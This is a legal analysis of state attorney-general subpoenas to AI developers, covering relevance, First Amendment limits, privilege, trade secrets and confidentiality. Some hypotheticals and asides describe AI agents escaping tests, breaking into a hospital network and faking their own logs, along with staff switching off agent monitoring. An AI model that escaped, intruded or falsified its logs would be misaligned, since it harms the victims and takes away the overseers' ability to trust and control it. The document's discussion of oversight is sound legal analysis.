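An attorney general with good evidence of violations can still lose by asking for too much. In 2013 New York's attorney general, Eric Schneiderman, suspected that many Airbnb hosts were illegally renting out apartments for short stays and failing to pay hotel taxes. He subpoenaed a spreadsheet of every host in the state, with names, addresses, dates, prices and revenue. CBS New York's *Judge Blocks State AG's Subpoena About Airbnb Sublets* put the number of hosts at nearly 16,000 over three years.

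In *Airbnb, Inc. v Schneiderman* (2014), Justice Gerald Connolly, a trial judge in Albany County, accepted that the subpoena had a factual basis. An investigator had searched Airbnb for entire homes in New York City in the first week of December and found more than 1,000. Tax records also suggested that few hosts had registered to pay the city's hotel tax.

But the housing law applied automatically only in cities of at least 325,000 people, and it concerned stays of less than 30 days. The city's hotel tax did not apply to people who rented out rooms only a few times a year. Schneiderman had not limited his demand in any of these ways, so it would have covered someone in an Adirondack village who had rented out a spare room for one weekend. Connolly found that the subpoena sought irrelevant material, and he quashed the entire subpoena instead of striking only the irrelevant parts.

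Connolly rejected Airbnb's other main arguments. He found its claim of undue burden unsupported and noted that its privacy policy allowed it to disclose users' information in response to subpoenas.

WNYC's *Judge Says Airbnb Can Keep Its Secrets* (2014) reported that Schneiderman planned to issue a new subpoena the next day. State Senator Krueger (2014), in *Statement on Judge Connolly's Decision in Airbnb Subpoena Litigation*, called the ruling a "pyrrhic victory" for the company. She was mostly right, as Airbnb agreed later that month to provide data with the hosts' identities removed, and to identify particular hosts if the attorney general's office wanted to investigate them further.

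A subpoena under SB 53 could easily be overbroad in the same way as Schneiderman's. SB 53's duties concern very large models, so a demand for test results from "all AI systems" would also cover systems outside those duties, such as the company's spam filter.

### Cost and volume

Companies often object that a subpoena would be too burdensome to answer, but courts are rarely sympathetic. When Abrams Fensterman complained that it would have to review thousands of pages and spend thousands of hours, Morales-Minerva replied, quoting an earlier case, that the test was "relevancy, and not quantity". The firm had also ignored the attorney general's invitation to propose a narrower demand. The federal appeals court in *Adams v. Fed. Trade Comm'n* (1961) likewise held that breadth alone does not justify refusing to enforce a demand for relevant material.

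Under the federal decisions that Calero discusses, a company that objects to a subpoena as too burdensome must provide evidence that compliance would seriously disrupt its normal operations. That standard is difficult for a developer with billions of dollars in revenue to meet. The company may also lose the objection if it has not first tried to resolve the problem with the agency.

Still, the Supreme Court recognized in *Oklahoma Press* that an overzealous investigation could become ruinously expensive, and a developer could make a respectable argument about its burden if it gave specifics. An engineer might swear that the logs of one test fill several petabytes, that copying them would occupy a storage system for six weeks, and that they contain customers' files. The attorney general could then accept a sample, or only the entries from days with alerts. An objection to the hours its lawyers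 would need to read everything would be less persuasive if the developer sold an AI model that reviews legal documents, because it could use the model to help with the work.

An attorney general can also make a subpoena much less burdensome by asking how a system works before asking for its data. In *Matter of Hoyt Transp. Corp. v Attorney General* (2022), the office was investigating a school bus company for letting its engines idle illegally. The company had already produced about 6,600 pages and one witness. The office then asked for contracts and communications about the GPS system that recorded idling, but not for the GPS data. Justice Arlene Bluth ordered the company to comply. She also warned that the office did not have a "blank check" to investigate indefinitely, and asked why it had not sued if it already had evidence of tens of thousands of violations.

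### One request in three versions

Take the earlier example of a developer whose product page promises that it monitors every AI agent it runs, and a former employee who reports otherwise. Suppose the promise dates from January 2025, and the employee, an engineer, has chat messages in which staff agree to switch off the monitoring of a cybersecurity test called Lantern on two weekends in March 2026. Either attorney general might ask for:

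- **One test:** access logs, monitoring alerts and staff messages about monitoring for the agents in Lantern, from March 1 to March 31, 2026
- **All monitoring:** all monitoring records for every agent used inside the company since January 2025
- **Everything:** all documents concerning the company's internal use of AI

The request about Lantern should succeed in both states. In California, the attorney general has authority to investigate a possibly false statement to customers, the name and dates make the demand definite, and the records are directly relevant to the promise. In New York, the engineer's messages provide a factual basis, and under *Myerson* a limited first inquiry needs less evidence. The developer could still ask to leave out customers' data or legal advice.

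A California judge could well enforce the request for all monitoring records too. The developer promised to monitor every agent, so records about any of them could be relevant to whether the promise was true. Its best remaining argument would be that compliance is too burdensome, which it would have to prove.

New York's attorney general would have a harder time, because two weekends in one test are weak support for a demand that covers the whole company. *Hogan* helps a little, since the court allowed a very long period that matched the suspected conduct. But the office would do better to ask first for a list of every time anyone switched off monitoring, and then for the logs from those periods. If the list showed 40 weekends instead of two, the office would have a much stronger basis for a broad demand.

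The request for everything would probably fail in both states. If AI agents write most of the company's code, almost every engineering document concerns internal AI use, and so does a job advertisement that a recruiter had a chatbot write. In California, the request would be too indefinite, and most of the documents would be irrelevant to whether the company monitored its agents. In New York, it would resemble Myerson's demand for a moving company's entire books, and would also have the problem that Connolly found in the Airbnb subpoena.

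A judge in either state might narrow the demand instead of rejecting it, as Justice Kelley did with some of the demands to Lab Worq. But an attorney general who relied on the judge to do so could spend months in court and then have to start again with the request about Lantern.

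## Limits from the US Constitution and federal law

A demand for one month of records about the Lantern test would probably satisfy both states' rules on relevance and breadth. It could still violate the US Constitution, for example if the attorney general issued it to punish the developer for opposing a bill. Federal courts often refused to hear such claims until a state court had enforced the subpoena. The US Supreme Court rejected that approach in April 2026 in a case about a nonprofit's donors, and developers may now try to use the decision to protect some internal records.

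### The First Choice decision

First Choice Women's Resource Centers is a Christian nonprofit that runs five pregnancy centers in New Jersey and opposes abortion. In 2022 the state's attorney general, Matthew Platkin, set up a strike force on reproductive rights. In a public alert, the strike force accused such centers of giving misleading information about abortion and asked for complaints. Platkin subpoenaed First Choice in 2023, though nobody had complained about it.

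According to Oyez, a website about Supreme Court cases, the state investigated First Choice because it thought the group might be stressing to donors that it opposed abortion while playing this down on its websites for clients. Investigators also questioned some of the group's medical claims and whether unlicensed staff were doing work that required a license.

The subpoena covered 28 categories of documents. One would have revealed the names, phone numbers, addresses and employers of everyone who had donated other than through one web page. Alliance Defending Freedom's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Plaintiff's Renewed Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), a brief by First Choice's lawyers, puts the number of donations at about 5,000. Platkin later said his office wanted to call a sample of donors to find out whether First Choice had misled them.

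First Choice sued Platkin in federal court under section 1983, a civil rights statute that lets people sue state officials for violating their constitutional rights. It argued that people would stop donating if a hostile attorney general could learn who they were. Platkin then asked a state court to enforce the subpoena. The federal district court twice dismissed the suit as premature. The judge reasoned that First Choice had not yet been injured, because no state court had ordered it to hand over the names, and a plaintiff needs an injury to have standing in federal court. The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for New Jersey, agreed, with one judge dissenting.

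The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision in *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026). McDonnell, a lawyer at Americans United for Life, which filed a brief supporting First Choice, describes the opinion in detail in *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport*. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote for all nine justices that the demand for donors' names was itself an injury because it discouraged people from associating with the group. The injury began when Platkin made the demand and would continue as long as the subpoena was outstanding.

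Gorsuch relied heavily on *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958). Alabama's attorney general had demanded the names of the NAACP's members in the state, and the Court held that forcing the group to hand them over would violate the members' freedom of association. Donors to First Choice also said in sworn statements that they would have been less likely to give if they had known New Jersey's attorney general might get their names.

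The justices decided only that First Choice could sue, not whether the subpoena violated the First Amendment. The day after the ruling, Platkin's successor, Jennifer Davenport, urged the state court to decide whether the subpoena was enforceable. On June 15 First Choice asked the federal district court to block it, according to Bloomberg Law's *NJ Pregnancy Center Renews Subpoena Fight Post SCOTUS Ruling* (2026). By then the subpoena was more than two and a half years old. First Choice had produced over 2,300 pages of other documents, but no court had decided whether New Jersey was entitled to the donors' names.

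### The states' objections

Twenty attorneys general supported New Jersey in a brief, according to *AG Campbell Urges SCOTUS To Protect States' Use Of Investigative Subpoenas* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2025). They feared that companies would rush to federal court instead of negotiating. The Washington State Attorney General's Office, which co-led the brief, argued that without investigative subpoenas the states would have to sue on limited information, which would be bad for both sides. This worry is reasonable because a subpoena sometimes clears a company.

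The main argument was that a subpoena that is not self-executing cannot injure anyone until a court enforces it. Gorsuch answered that the document "commanded" First Choice to produce the names and warned of contempt. A sensible donor would take that seriously, even though only a court could enforce the subpoena.

New Jersey also pointed out that it had exempted donors who used one web page, and had later offered to ask only about people who gave through two websites. The Court replied that these limits affected how much the state had burdened First Choice's rights, but standing depended on whether it had burdened them at all. A promise of confidentiality did not defeat standing either, because the names could leak, and donors might object to the attorney general having them even if nobody else ever saw them. The confidentiality rules in California's Government Code therefore would not prevent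 a developer from making a similar claim.

Sidley's *Supreme Court's First Choice Decision May Expand Federal Court Options*, a law firm's analysis, notes that the states also argued that their own courts were perfectly able to protect constitutional rights. The justices did not dispute this, but Congress had passed section 1983 to give people a choice of court. The justices also worried about a "preclusion trap", in which a company that loses in state court is then barred by that judgment from suing in federal court. For example, after New Jersey's courts enforced a subpoena about the gunmaker Smith & Wesson's advertising, the Third Circuit held in 2024 that the company could not raise its constitutional claims again in federal court.

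### Earlier rulings on when a company can sue

Before *First Choice*, federal appeals courts disagreed about whether the recipient of a state subpoena could sue before a state court enforced it. In 2014 Mississippi's attorney general, Jim Hood, sent Google a 79-page subpoena about illegal drugs, pirated films and other unlawful material that people could find through its services. A federal judge blocked it. In *Google v. Hood* (2016), the Fifth Circuit lifted the order because the subpoena was not self-executing and Google could raise its objections in state court.

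The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, took a similar view in *Twitter v. Paxton* (2022). Five days after Twitter banned Donald Trump in January 2021, Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton demanded its records on how it moderated posts. Twitter called this retaliation and sued in California. The court held that the suit was premature because Texas had not yet tried to enforce the demand and Twitter had not shown a sufficient injury.

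The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result in *Media Matters v. Paxton* (2025). Media Matters, a left-leaning watchdog, had reported in November 2023 that the social network X was showing companies' advertisements next to pro-Nazi posts. Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton opened an investigation within days and demanded the group's records. The court upheld an order blocking the demand, partly because Media Matters had shown that it was already holding back its reporting.

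*First Choice* is much closer to the D.C. Circuit's view. A federal court can no longer dismiss a First Amendment claim just because a state subpoena is not self-executing. But Google or Twitter might still lose today. First Choice had donors who swore that the demand affected their willingness to give, and Media Matters had journalists who had dropped stories. A developer that offered only its lawyers' prediction that staff might become cautious would have a weaker case.

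The change matters more in California than in New York, because the recipient of a section 11181 subpoena may have no other way to get an early ruling. In New York, a company can already get one by moving to quash, so a federal suit mainly gives it another judge, who may be more sympathetic.

Most objections to a subpoena still would not get a company into federal court early. A developer that argues a demand is too sweeping under the *Morton Salt* test, for example, has lost little except legal fees until it has to comply. Gorsuch distinguished *Reisman v. Caplin*, a 1964 case about federal tax summonses, because the plaintiffs there had complained only of what might happen if a court enforced the summonses. Sidley also reads the holding as narrow and doubts that it will help a company that cannot identify a concrete, immediate harm.

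Attorneys general may also respond by petitioning sooner to enforce their subpoenas in state court, because federal judges sometimes stay out of a dispute that is already before a state court, under rules called abstention doctrines. New Jersey did not argue that any of these doctrines applied, so the justices did not have to consider them. Filing sooner may not work, because the Third Circuit refused to abstain in an earlier round of the Smith & Wesson litigation.

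### A New York court applies the First Amendment

State judges must apply the First Amendment too, and they sometimes narrow a subpoena because of it. In 2013 New York's attorney general, Eric Schneiderman, subpoenaed the Evergreen Association, which ran anti-abortion pregnancy centers in New York City. He suspected its staff of practicing medicine without a license.

In *Evergreen Association v. Schneiderman* (2017), the Appellate Division accepted that the New York Attorney General had enough facts to investigate. But it found that the subpoena intruded on Evergreen's freedom of association more than the investigation required. The court narrowed the subpoena but did not quash it entirely, unlike Justice Connolly in the Airbnb case.

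A developer with a good First Amendment objection could probably achieve a similar result. The attorney general would still get the records that bore directly on the suspected violation, but the developer could withhold, for example, its correspondence with a campaign group.

### Which internal AI records might qualify

When a demand burdens freedom of association, a court generally applies a test called exacting scrutiny. The demand must be substantially related to a sufficiently important government interest and narrowly tailored to that interest.

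California's attorney general failed this test in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021). The office required charities to identify anyone who had given them more than $5,000 in a year, supposedly to help it detect fraud. The Supreme Court found that the office seldom used the information for that purpose and wanted it mainly for convenience. A subpoena to one developer about one suspected lie would be easier to defend, because the office would not be collecting names from thousands of organizations it had no reason to suspect.

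The AI company records most similar to First Choice's donor list are those of contacts with advocacy groups. If a state's attorney general demanded all of a developer's messages with other members of a coalition against a state AI bill, small nonprofits might leave the coalition to avoid an investigation. Sidley lists coalition records and advocacy contacts among the materials that could support a federal claim. New Jersey also subpoenaed all documents about First Choice's relationships with three partner organizations. First Choice is challenging that demand too, so the district court may soon offer some guidance.

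Lobbying papers have similar protection. In *Perry v. Schwarzenegger* (2010), two same-sex couples challenging Proposition 8, California's ban on same-sex marriage, sought the internal campaign messages of the ban's official supporters. The Ninth Circuit protected the core campaign members' private strategy discussions because the couples had not shown a sufficient need for them. A developer could make the same argument about a memo on how to persuade senators to vote against a bill.

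But a developer could not protect a technical report just by attaching it to that memo. If an engineer wrote that agents had escaped a test four times, and a lobbyist later used the report to prepare for a hearing, the attorney general could still demand the original from the engineering team. The office would rarely need the lobbyist's files unless it suspected that the company had lied to the Legislature.

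The identities of employees who make safety complaints are also sensitive, because an engineer might keep quiet if her complaint could end up in a government file with her name on it. *Decision Analysis—First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport* (2026), by the law firm King & Spalding, advises companies to ask whether a demand could chill "reporting" as well as speech and association, and mentions sensitive employee information.

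This argument is harder for the company to make because it would be speaking for people who had complained about it. The NAACP could speak for its members because the group and its members wanted the same thing. A developer accused of ignoring a complaint has an interest in hiding it, while the engineer who made the complaint may well want the attorney general to read it. The attorney general could also avoid most of the problem by accepting complaints with the names removed, at least at first. A staff group that had organized its own petition would have a better claim, and could bring it without the company.

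Developers also decide what their models may say, such as whether a chatbot should give opinions on abortion, and they can compare these choices to a newspaper's editorial decisions. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court reasoned that a social media company engages in expression when it decides which posts to include in a feed and how to arrange them. The Court did not decide whether the same is true of a company that trains an AI model. Even newspapers do not have complete protection, since the Court in *Herbert v. Lando* (1979) let a man suing for defamation question journalists about their editorial decisions.

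This argument fits poorly with most internal use. A policy on political answers in a public chatbot at least concerns speech to an audience, but when an agent tests code inside the company, nobody is deciding what the public should read. A developer might claim protection for the instructions that shape the agent's behavior. However, an attorney general investigating an escape would want those instructions in order to learn how it happened, a purpose unrelated to the company's opinions.

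Usage logs are even harder to protect under the First Amendment. A typical log might record that an agent started at 2:14 a.m., opened 300 files and tried to connect to an outside server. Disclosing this does not reveal who belongs to a group or supports a cause. A company could argue that its engineers would run fewer bold experiments if regulators might read the logs, but almost any business could make a similar complaint about its financial records. Courts do not usually treat general caution about being investigated as a First Amendment injury.

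Some logs do contain protected speech. An engineer might have used an internal model to draft a letter to a reporter or plan a union meeting, and the log could include that conversation. The company would have good grounds for removing the conversation, but not for withholding the agent's 300 files. A company that wanted to withhold all the logs would need another argument, such as a claim that disclosure would take its trade secrets without compensation.

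### Retaliation claims

A retaliation claim concerns why the attorney general issued the subpoena, so it doesn't depend on whether the records are sensitive. A successful claim can block the entire subpoena, including any demand for ordinary usage logs.

Alliance Defending Freedom's brief sets out the usual test for a First Amendment retaliation claim. The subpoena's recipient must show that it engaged in protected speech or association, that the official did something serious enough to deter an ordinary person from continuing, and that retaliation was a substantial or motivating factor. The official can still win by proving that the office would have issued the subpoena anyway.

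First Choice points to Platkin's statements as evidence of motive, because he had called anti-abortion groups "extremists" and promised action against pregnancy centers. His office also investigated First Choice without having received a complaint, but did not investigate Planned Parenthood, which provides abortions and which First Choice accuses of making misleading claims of its own. No court has accepted this account, and New Jersey's concerns about the client websites could instead explain the investigation.

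The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press joined a case about donors to argue that a retaliatory demand burdens a news organization immediately, and that the organization should therefore be able to go straight to federal court (*First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Platkin*, 2025). This seems right for a small newsroom, because a long investigation can use up its budget and frighten its sources even if the state never wins a ruling.

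AI developers are richer, but they also criticize officials and oppose bills. Suppose a developer pays for advertisements against an AI safety bill, the attorney general calls the company "a menace", and a subpoena arrives a week later. The timing would look like retaliation. If the company's agents had just broken into a hospital's network, the attorney general could still show fairly easily that the office would have investigated anyway, especially if it had sent similar demands to other developers after similar incidents.

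Judges should be careful about treating an attorney general's harsh public comments as proof of retaliation. Attorneys general are elected and often criticize industries they believe are breaking the law. Calling a company reckless after its agents attack someone is very different from threatening to investigate it unless it withdraws its advertisements.

California's attorney general may be somewhat more exposed to these claims than New York's. Because California's office can start an investigation without prior evidence, it may have little to show a federal judge who asks why it chose this company. The evidence that New York courts require could also rebut an accusation of bad motive. A short memo written before the subpoena, citing the incident and the suspected violation, would help in either state.

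Sometimes an objection succeeds without a court ruling. In November 2026, West Virginia's attorney general withdrew a subpoena to the education fund of a citizen action group, which had said the investigation threatened free speech, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *West Virginia attorney general drops subpoena of advocacy group's education fund* (2026). King & Spalding expects *First Choice* to give subpoena recipients more leverage in negotiations, and suggests regulators may respond by writing more precise demands.

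### Federal preemption

Congress can also restrict state investigations, because a valid federal statute preempts, or overrides, conflicting state law. Such a statute can bar an attorney general from issuing subpoenas while still allowing the office to sue.

In 2005 New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, asked several national banks for lending records to find out whether they had discriminated against minority borrowers. In *Cuomo v. Clearing House Association* (2009), the US Supreme Court held that federal banking law barred the office from issuing its own subpoenas to those banks, although it could still sue them for violating state law. Under a similar rule for AI developers, an attorney general would need enough evidence to sue before being able to compel a developer to hand over internal records.

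No such rule existed when President Donald Trump signed an executive order on state AI laws on December 11, 2025. In the order, he told the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge those laws in court. He told the Commerce Department to identify state AI laws it considered onerous and to withhold some federal broadband money from states that had them. He also asked federal regulators to consider standards and policies that might displace state rules, and called for a bill that would displace them nationally.

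An executive order directs federal agencies, but it cannot repeal a state statute. To override SB 53, the administration would need an act of Congress, a valid regulation issued under such an act, or a court ruling that SB 53 is unconstitutional. The Justice Department could argue that California is burdening interstate commerce by regulating how companies develop AI elsewhere. But in 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument against a California law on pork, even though farmers in other states raised nearly all of the pigs.

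In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing many of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed that provision in July by 99 votes to 1, and an attempt to add a similar measure to that year's defense bill also failed. Congress does not appear to have enacted a general override of state AI laws by early December 2026, and New York was still preparing to enforce the RAISE Act in November.

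The order is directed mainly at state AI laws, and the House bill made an exception for general laws that treated AI the same way as comparable systems. An attorney general using general consumer law to investigate whether a developer lied to its customers would therefore have had a good argument that the investigation could continue under either.

But preemption of the AI statutes would still remove some grounds for a subpoena. If Congress overrode SB 53, Bonta could no longer demand records to find out whether a developer had followed its safety framework as the act requires. He also could not borrow the act through the UCL, because the act would no longer impose a valid state duty. New York would have the same problem if it tried to use the RAISE Act under section 63(12). The developer that quietly automates its research would be much harder to investigate, while one that made false claims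 about its monitoring would be about as easy to investigate as before.

A developer might go further and argue that using the UCL to control how it tests models amounts to AI regulation. That argument would be more convincing against an injunction requiring a particular kind of test environment than against a subpoena for records of what happened in one.

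## Trade secrets, privilege and the confidentiality of what is handed over

Companies that receive a subpoena often object that the records are confidential, which can mean several very different things in law. If an engineer emails the company's lawyer to ask whether an agent's escape counts as a reportable incident, the company can refuse to hand over the email. It will usually have to produce the test logs from that night, even if they would be valuable to a competitor, but it may have a right to stop the attorney general from sharing them. If a manager wrote a memo to colleagues admitting that the team had ignored an alert, the company's wish to keep it private has no legal force, even if the memo is stamped "confidential."

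### Incident reviews run by lawyers

Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice, in investigations as well as trials. A related rule protects work product, the material lawyers prepare for a client. In both states, protection for a lawyer's own opinions and legal research is close to absolute, but a judge can sometimes order a company to hand over other work product if the investigator has a strong enough need.

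After a serious escape, a developer would probably hire a law firm to interview the engineers, hire security experts and write a report. The US Supreme Court considered a similar review in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), in which a drug company's lawyers had sent managers a questionnaire about payments to foreign officials and the federal tax agency wanted the answers. The Court protected the answers but held that attorney-client privilege covers communications, not the underlying facts. An attorney general therefore could not demand to know what an engineer told the law firm, but could ask the engineer under oath what the agents did. Giving the lawyers a copy of logs that already existed does not make those logs privileged.

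Whether privilege covers the report itself is harder to decide. In *Spectrum Systems v. Chemical Bank* (1991), New York's Court of Appeals protected a law firm's report on suspected fraud because the firm had written it mainly to give legal advice. But the court warned that a report is not privileged merely because a lawyer conducted the investigation.

Capital One lost a dispute of this kind after a hacker stole customers' data in 2019. The bank already had a contract with Mandiant, a security company, to investigate such incidents, but after the breach its law firm signed a new agreement with Mandiant for essentially the same work. In 2020 a federal judge in Virginia ordered the bank to give Mandiant's report to customers who were suing, finding that the bank would have commissioned a similar report even without the threat of lawsuits. State judges do not have to follow that decision, but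 a developer whose safety framework promises a technical review after every serious incident would be vulnerable to the same argument. The developer could reduce the risk by having engineers write an ordinary incident report, which the attorney general could get, and asking its lawyers for separate advice.

A developer that volunteers its lawyers' report to show that it acted responsibly risks losing privilege over the report in California. A state appeals court held in 2004 that McKesson had given up its privilege by sharing a law firm's report with federal investigators, even though the investigators had signed confidentiality agreements, so shareholders could obtain it too. A developer facing many private lawsuits therefore has good reason to withhold such a report even from an attorney general it trusts.

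The attorney-client privilege does not apply if the client sought the lawyer's help to commit a crime or fraud. If managers emailed a lawyer for help writing a summary they knew was false and intended to give to the state, a court could order the company to produce those emails.

### Why a company cannot refuse to incriminate itself

The Fifth Amendment lets a person refuse to give self-incriminating testimony, but the US Supreme Court held in *Hale v. Henkel* (1906) that a corporation has no such right. The Court reasoned that the state creates corporations and gives them their powers, so it may check whether they have abused those powers. The rule also has a practical basis, since corporate crime would be very hard to investigate if companies could withhold every damaging document.

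In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court required a man who ran two small companies to produce their records even though doing so might incriminate him. A developer's head of research would likewise have to hand over the company's messages about an escaped agent. But the head of research could refuse to answer questions about those messages if the answers might support a criminal charge, for example under California's computer crime law. The company would still have to answer written questions, through another employee if necessary.

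### Trade secrets

A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors do not know it and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. A developer's training methods and the design of its internal agents could easily qualify.

California gives the owner a limited privilege. Under section 1060 of the Evidence Code, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Evidence Code*, the owner can refuse to disclose a trade secret if this "will not tend to conceal fraud or otherwise work injustice". Justice Newsom (1992), in *Bridgestone/Firestone, Inc. v. Superior Court (Rios)*, explained how courts should apply it. Lydia Rios had died in a car accident in 1988, and her family blamed a Firestone tire. They wanted the formulas for its rubber. The court set out these steps:

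1. The company must prove that the information is a trade secret.
2. The other side must explain specifically why it needs the information to prove or defend a material part of the case, and why a fair result depends on it.
3. The company must show why a protective order, a court order that limits who can see the information and how they can use it, would not be enough.
4. Either side can propose a less intrusive alternative, but the company must show that it would be just as fair and not too burdensome for the other side.

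The family did not get the formulas. Their expert testified that the formulas would help explain why the tread had separated, but he did not say why he needed them to reach a conclusion. In another case he had reached one using only the tire's specifications.

An attorney general who demanded a developer's training recipe to check whether it monitored its agents would probably fail for the same reason. A demand for the monitoring logs is far easier to justify because the logs are direct evidence of what the company did. Source code falls in between. *California Court of Appeal Reverses Trial Court Order Compelling Disclosure* describes a software dispute in which a company wanted its opponent's code to find out why its product had not been integrated. The company lost because it had not shown that the code would reveal the reason, and because it could question witnesses instead. A judge might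 well treat a demand for model weights the same way.

A state agency may overcome a trade secret claim more easily than the private litigants in those cases. In the California Court of Appeal's *Agricultural Labor Relations Bd. v. Richard A. Glass Co* (1985), a labor agency subpoenaed records from a company that packed produce for growers. The company claimed that the growers' identities were trade secrets and refused to let even the agency's hearing judge inspect the records privately. As Newsom recounts, the appeals court required the company to prove how disclosure would hurt its business, and concluded that withholding the records would tend to be unjust to farmworkers. The commission that drafted section 1060 also noted that disclosure might be essential to uncover unfair competition, fraud or "the improper use of dangerous materials". That comment would help an attorney general investigating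 a false safety claim under the UCL.

Newsom's test is hard to apply to an investigation because it depends on what someone must prove in a lawsuit, and no lawsuit exists yet. A judge would probably have to look at the suspected violation instead.

New York courts also use a shifting burden. In a private case summarized by New York Appellate Digest (2014), the objecting witness had only a "minimal initial burden" of showing that a trade secret existed. The other side then had to show that the information was indispensable and that it could not get it any other way. Judges often order disclosure with conditions. The New York Appellate Division required a company to sign a confidentiality agreement before it could see a contract in *Conley & Son Excavating Co., Ltd. v Delta Alliance, LLC*, and limited access to proprietary documents to the parties, their lawyers and the experts they had hired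 in *Terwilliger v. Max Co., Ltd* (2009).

An attorney general does not compete with the developer, so a judge has less reason to block disclosure than in a dispute between competitors. In either state, the judge is more likely to order the developer to produce the logs and allow only a few named people to read them.

### Customers' messages in the logs

The federal Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally bars companies that offer communications or data-processing services to the public from disclosing the contents of users' messages. The act lets investigators get some stored messages with a subpoena if they notify the user, but a federal appeals court held in *United States v. Warshak* (2010) that the Constitution requires a warrant for the contents of emails. Service providers now commonly insist on a warrant, which civil investigators normally cannot get. Investigators need only a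 subpoena for basic account details, such as a subscriber's name.

The act's coverage of conversations with a chatbot is unsettled. For data-processing services, the protection depends partly on whether the provider may use the contents only to provide storage and processing. A developer that also trains its models on customers' conversations might therefore fall outside that part of the act. An attorney general might still face constitutional objections from the customers.

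The act is much less of an obstacle to obtaining records of internal use. A developer that tests its own agents on its own computers is not providing a service to the public, so the agents' activity logs are generally not protected. Logs that combine internal records with customer conversations are more difficult. Suppose engineers tested a new monitoring system by running it on 10,000 real customer conversations. The developer could remove the conversations and still produce the time of each alert, the action the system took and the name of the engineer who reviewed it, which would be enough for most investigations of internal use.

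### Secrecy after production

*Government Code section 11183* (Public.Law) is the main safeguard once California's attorney general has the records. An officer who reveals confidential information about a company's business from its subpoenaed documents or written answers commits a misdemeanor and can no longer act for the department in any official capacity. The section allows disclosure in a report to the head of the department, in court testimony, and through the sharing that sections 11180.5 and 11181 permit.

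The section refers to "subpoenaed" documents, so it may not protect records that a company hands over voluntarily. A developer that wants to cooperate might sensibly ask for a subpoena first, or at least for a written confidentiality agreement.

Under California Government Code section 11181, Bonta can share evidence of unlawful activity with another state's attorney general only if that office is responsible for investigating the activity. The section does not mention private experts. If Bonta's office needed an outside engineer to interpret the logs, it would be wise to agree on terms with the developer first.

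New York's confidentiality rules depend on which power the attorney general uses. Public safety inquiries under section 63(8) have strict secrecy rules, but section 63(12) has no equivalent of California's section 11183. A developer that receives a section 63(12) subpoena therefore has more reason to negotiate a confidentiality agreement or ask a judge to impose conditions.

A promise of confidentiality is a much better answer to a claim about trade secrets than to one about donors' names, because the owner of a trade secret mostly fears that competitors will learn it. First Choice sued over its donors' names despite such a promise.

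### Public-records requests

Both states let anyone, including journalists and competitors, request government records. California's Public Records Act exempts the attorney general's investigation records, and the California Supreme Court held in *Williams v. Superior Court* (1993) that the exemption for investigatory files does not end when an investigation does. The exemption allows the office to withhold records but does not require it to. Section 11183 requires it to withhold a developer's business secrets.

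New York's Freedom of Information Law exempts trade secrets and other company records from disclosure if their release would substantially harm the company's competitive position. A separate exemption covers records whose release would interfere with an investigation or court case, so it becomes much weaker once the case is over. A third covers information whose release would endanger the security of computer systems, which could include a description of how an AI agent escaped. A developer can request trade-secret treatment when it submits its records. The agency must then notify the developer before releasing them, which gives the developer a chance to object.

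In *Washington Post v. New York State Insurance Department* (1984), New York's Court of Appeals held that an agency could not exempt documents from the state's Freedom of Information Law just by promising to keep them confidential. If Bonta sent a developer's incident reports to James, her office would need an exemption under that law to refuse a request for them. It would probably have one, at least while the investigation was open.

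A company may have to defend its secrets in court even if the agency is sympathetic. *Superior Court Decision Provides Roadmap for Protecting Trade Secret Information* discusses Waymo, a driverless car company that had to include sensitive details of its operations when it applied for a California permit in 2021. Waymo marked the application confidential, and when someone requested a copy, it went to court and protected the parts it considered trade secrets. A developer should probably mark its secrets page by page, since a claim that every page of a large production is secret is hard to believe.

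### When evidence reaches a court

Section 11181 allows the attorney general to present evidence from an investigation in court. The developer may then lose most of its confidentiality, because court files are generally public. California judges can seal a record only if an overriding interest outweighs the public's right to see it, and they must seal no more than necessary. New York judges must make a written finding of good cause before sealing a record.

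A judge would be much more likely to seal the code that an agent used to break into a server than a message showing that managers knew about the break-in. The message might damage the company more, but embarrassment is not a good reason for sealing. If the company refuses to comply with a subpoena, the attorney general's petition to enforce it is usually public, so refusing can draw attention to an investigation that had not been public.

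The two sides in a lawsuit exchange most documents without filing them, and protective orders cover these exchanges. The statute quoted in the California Court of Appeal's *Raymond Handling Concepts Corp. v. Superior Court (Zuelzke)* (1995) lets a judge limit disclosure of a trade secret to specified people or allow it "only in a specified way".

### Model weights and exploit details

Legal penalties for leaking do little to prevent hacks or accidents. In June 2022 the California Department of Justice, which the attorney general heads, accidentally exposed the personal details of about 192,000 people who had applied for permits to carry concealed guns. If someone stole a powerful model's weights from a government server, they could run the model without the developer's safeguards. A detailed account of an unfixed security flaw could also help attackers break into other companies that use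 the same software.

For this reason a developer has a strong case against sending copies of either, but not for denying investigators all access. Section 11181 allows them to "inspect" records as well as copy them. They could examine sensitive files at the developer's office, on a computer with no internet connection, and take away only the extracts they needed. Companies in patent lawsuits have inspected each other's source code in this way for years. If the investigators wanted to know how a model behaved, the developer could agree to run tests while they watched.

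Supervised inspection could let the developer see which files interest the investigators, and a team that can visit only on weekdays will work slowly. AI agents can also fake their own logs, as OpenAI's did, so an inspector would want access to the original systems rather than exports prepared by someone else.

Redaction is a less burdensome way to protect confidential details. A developer could black out the commands an agent used and leave the date, the affected systems and the names of the people who knew. The risk is that the company decides what to hide, and OpenAI's redactions to the records it produced in 2026 were disputed. An attorney general can ask for a list explaining each redaction and, if the explanations are poor, ask a judge to privately compare the original with the redacted version.

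### xAI's challenge to the training-data law

In December 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Bonta over California's Assembly Bill 2013. The law requires developers of publicly available generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their training data on their websites. The summary must cover 12 topics, including the data's sources, its size and whether it contains personal information. The company now calls itself SpaceXAI, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*.

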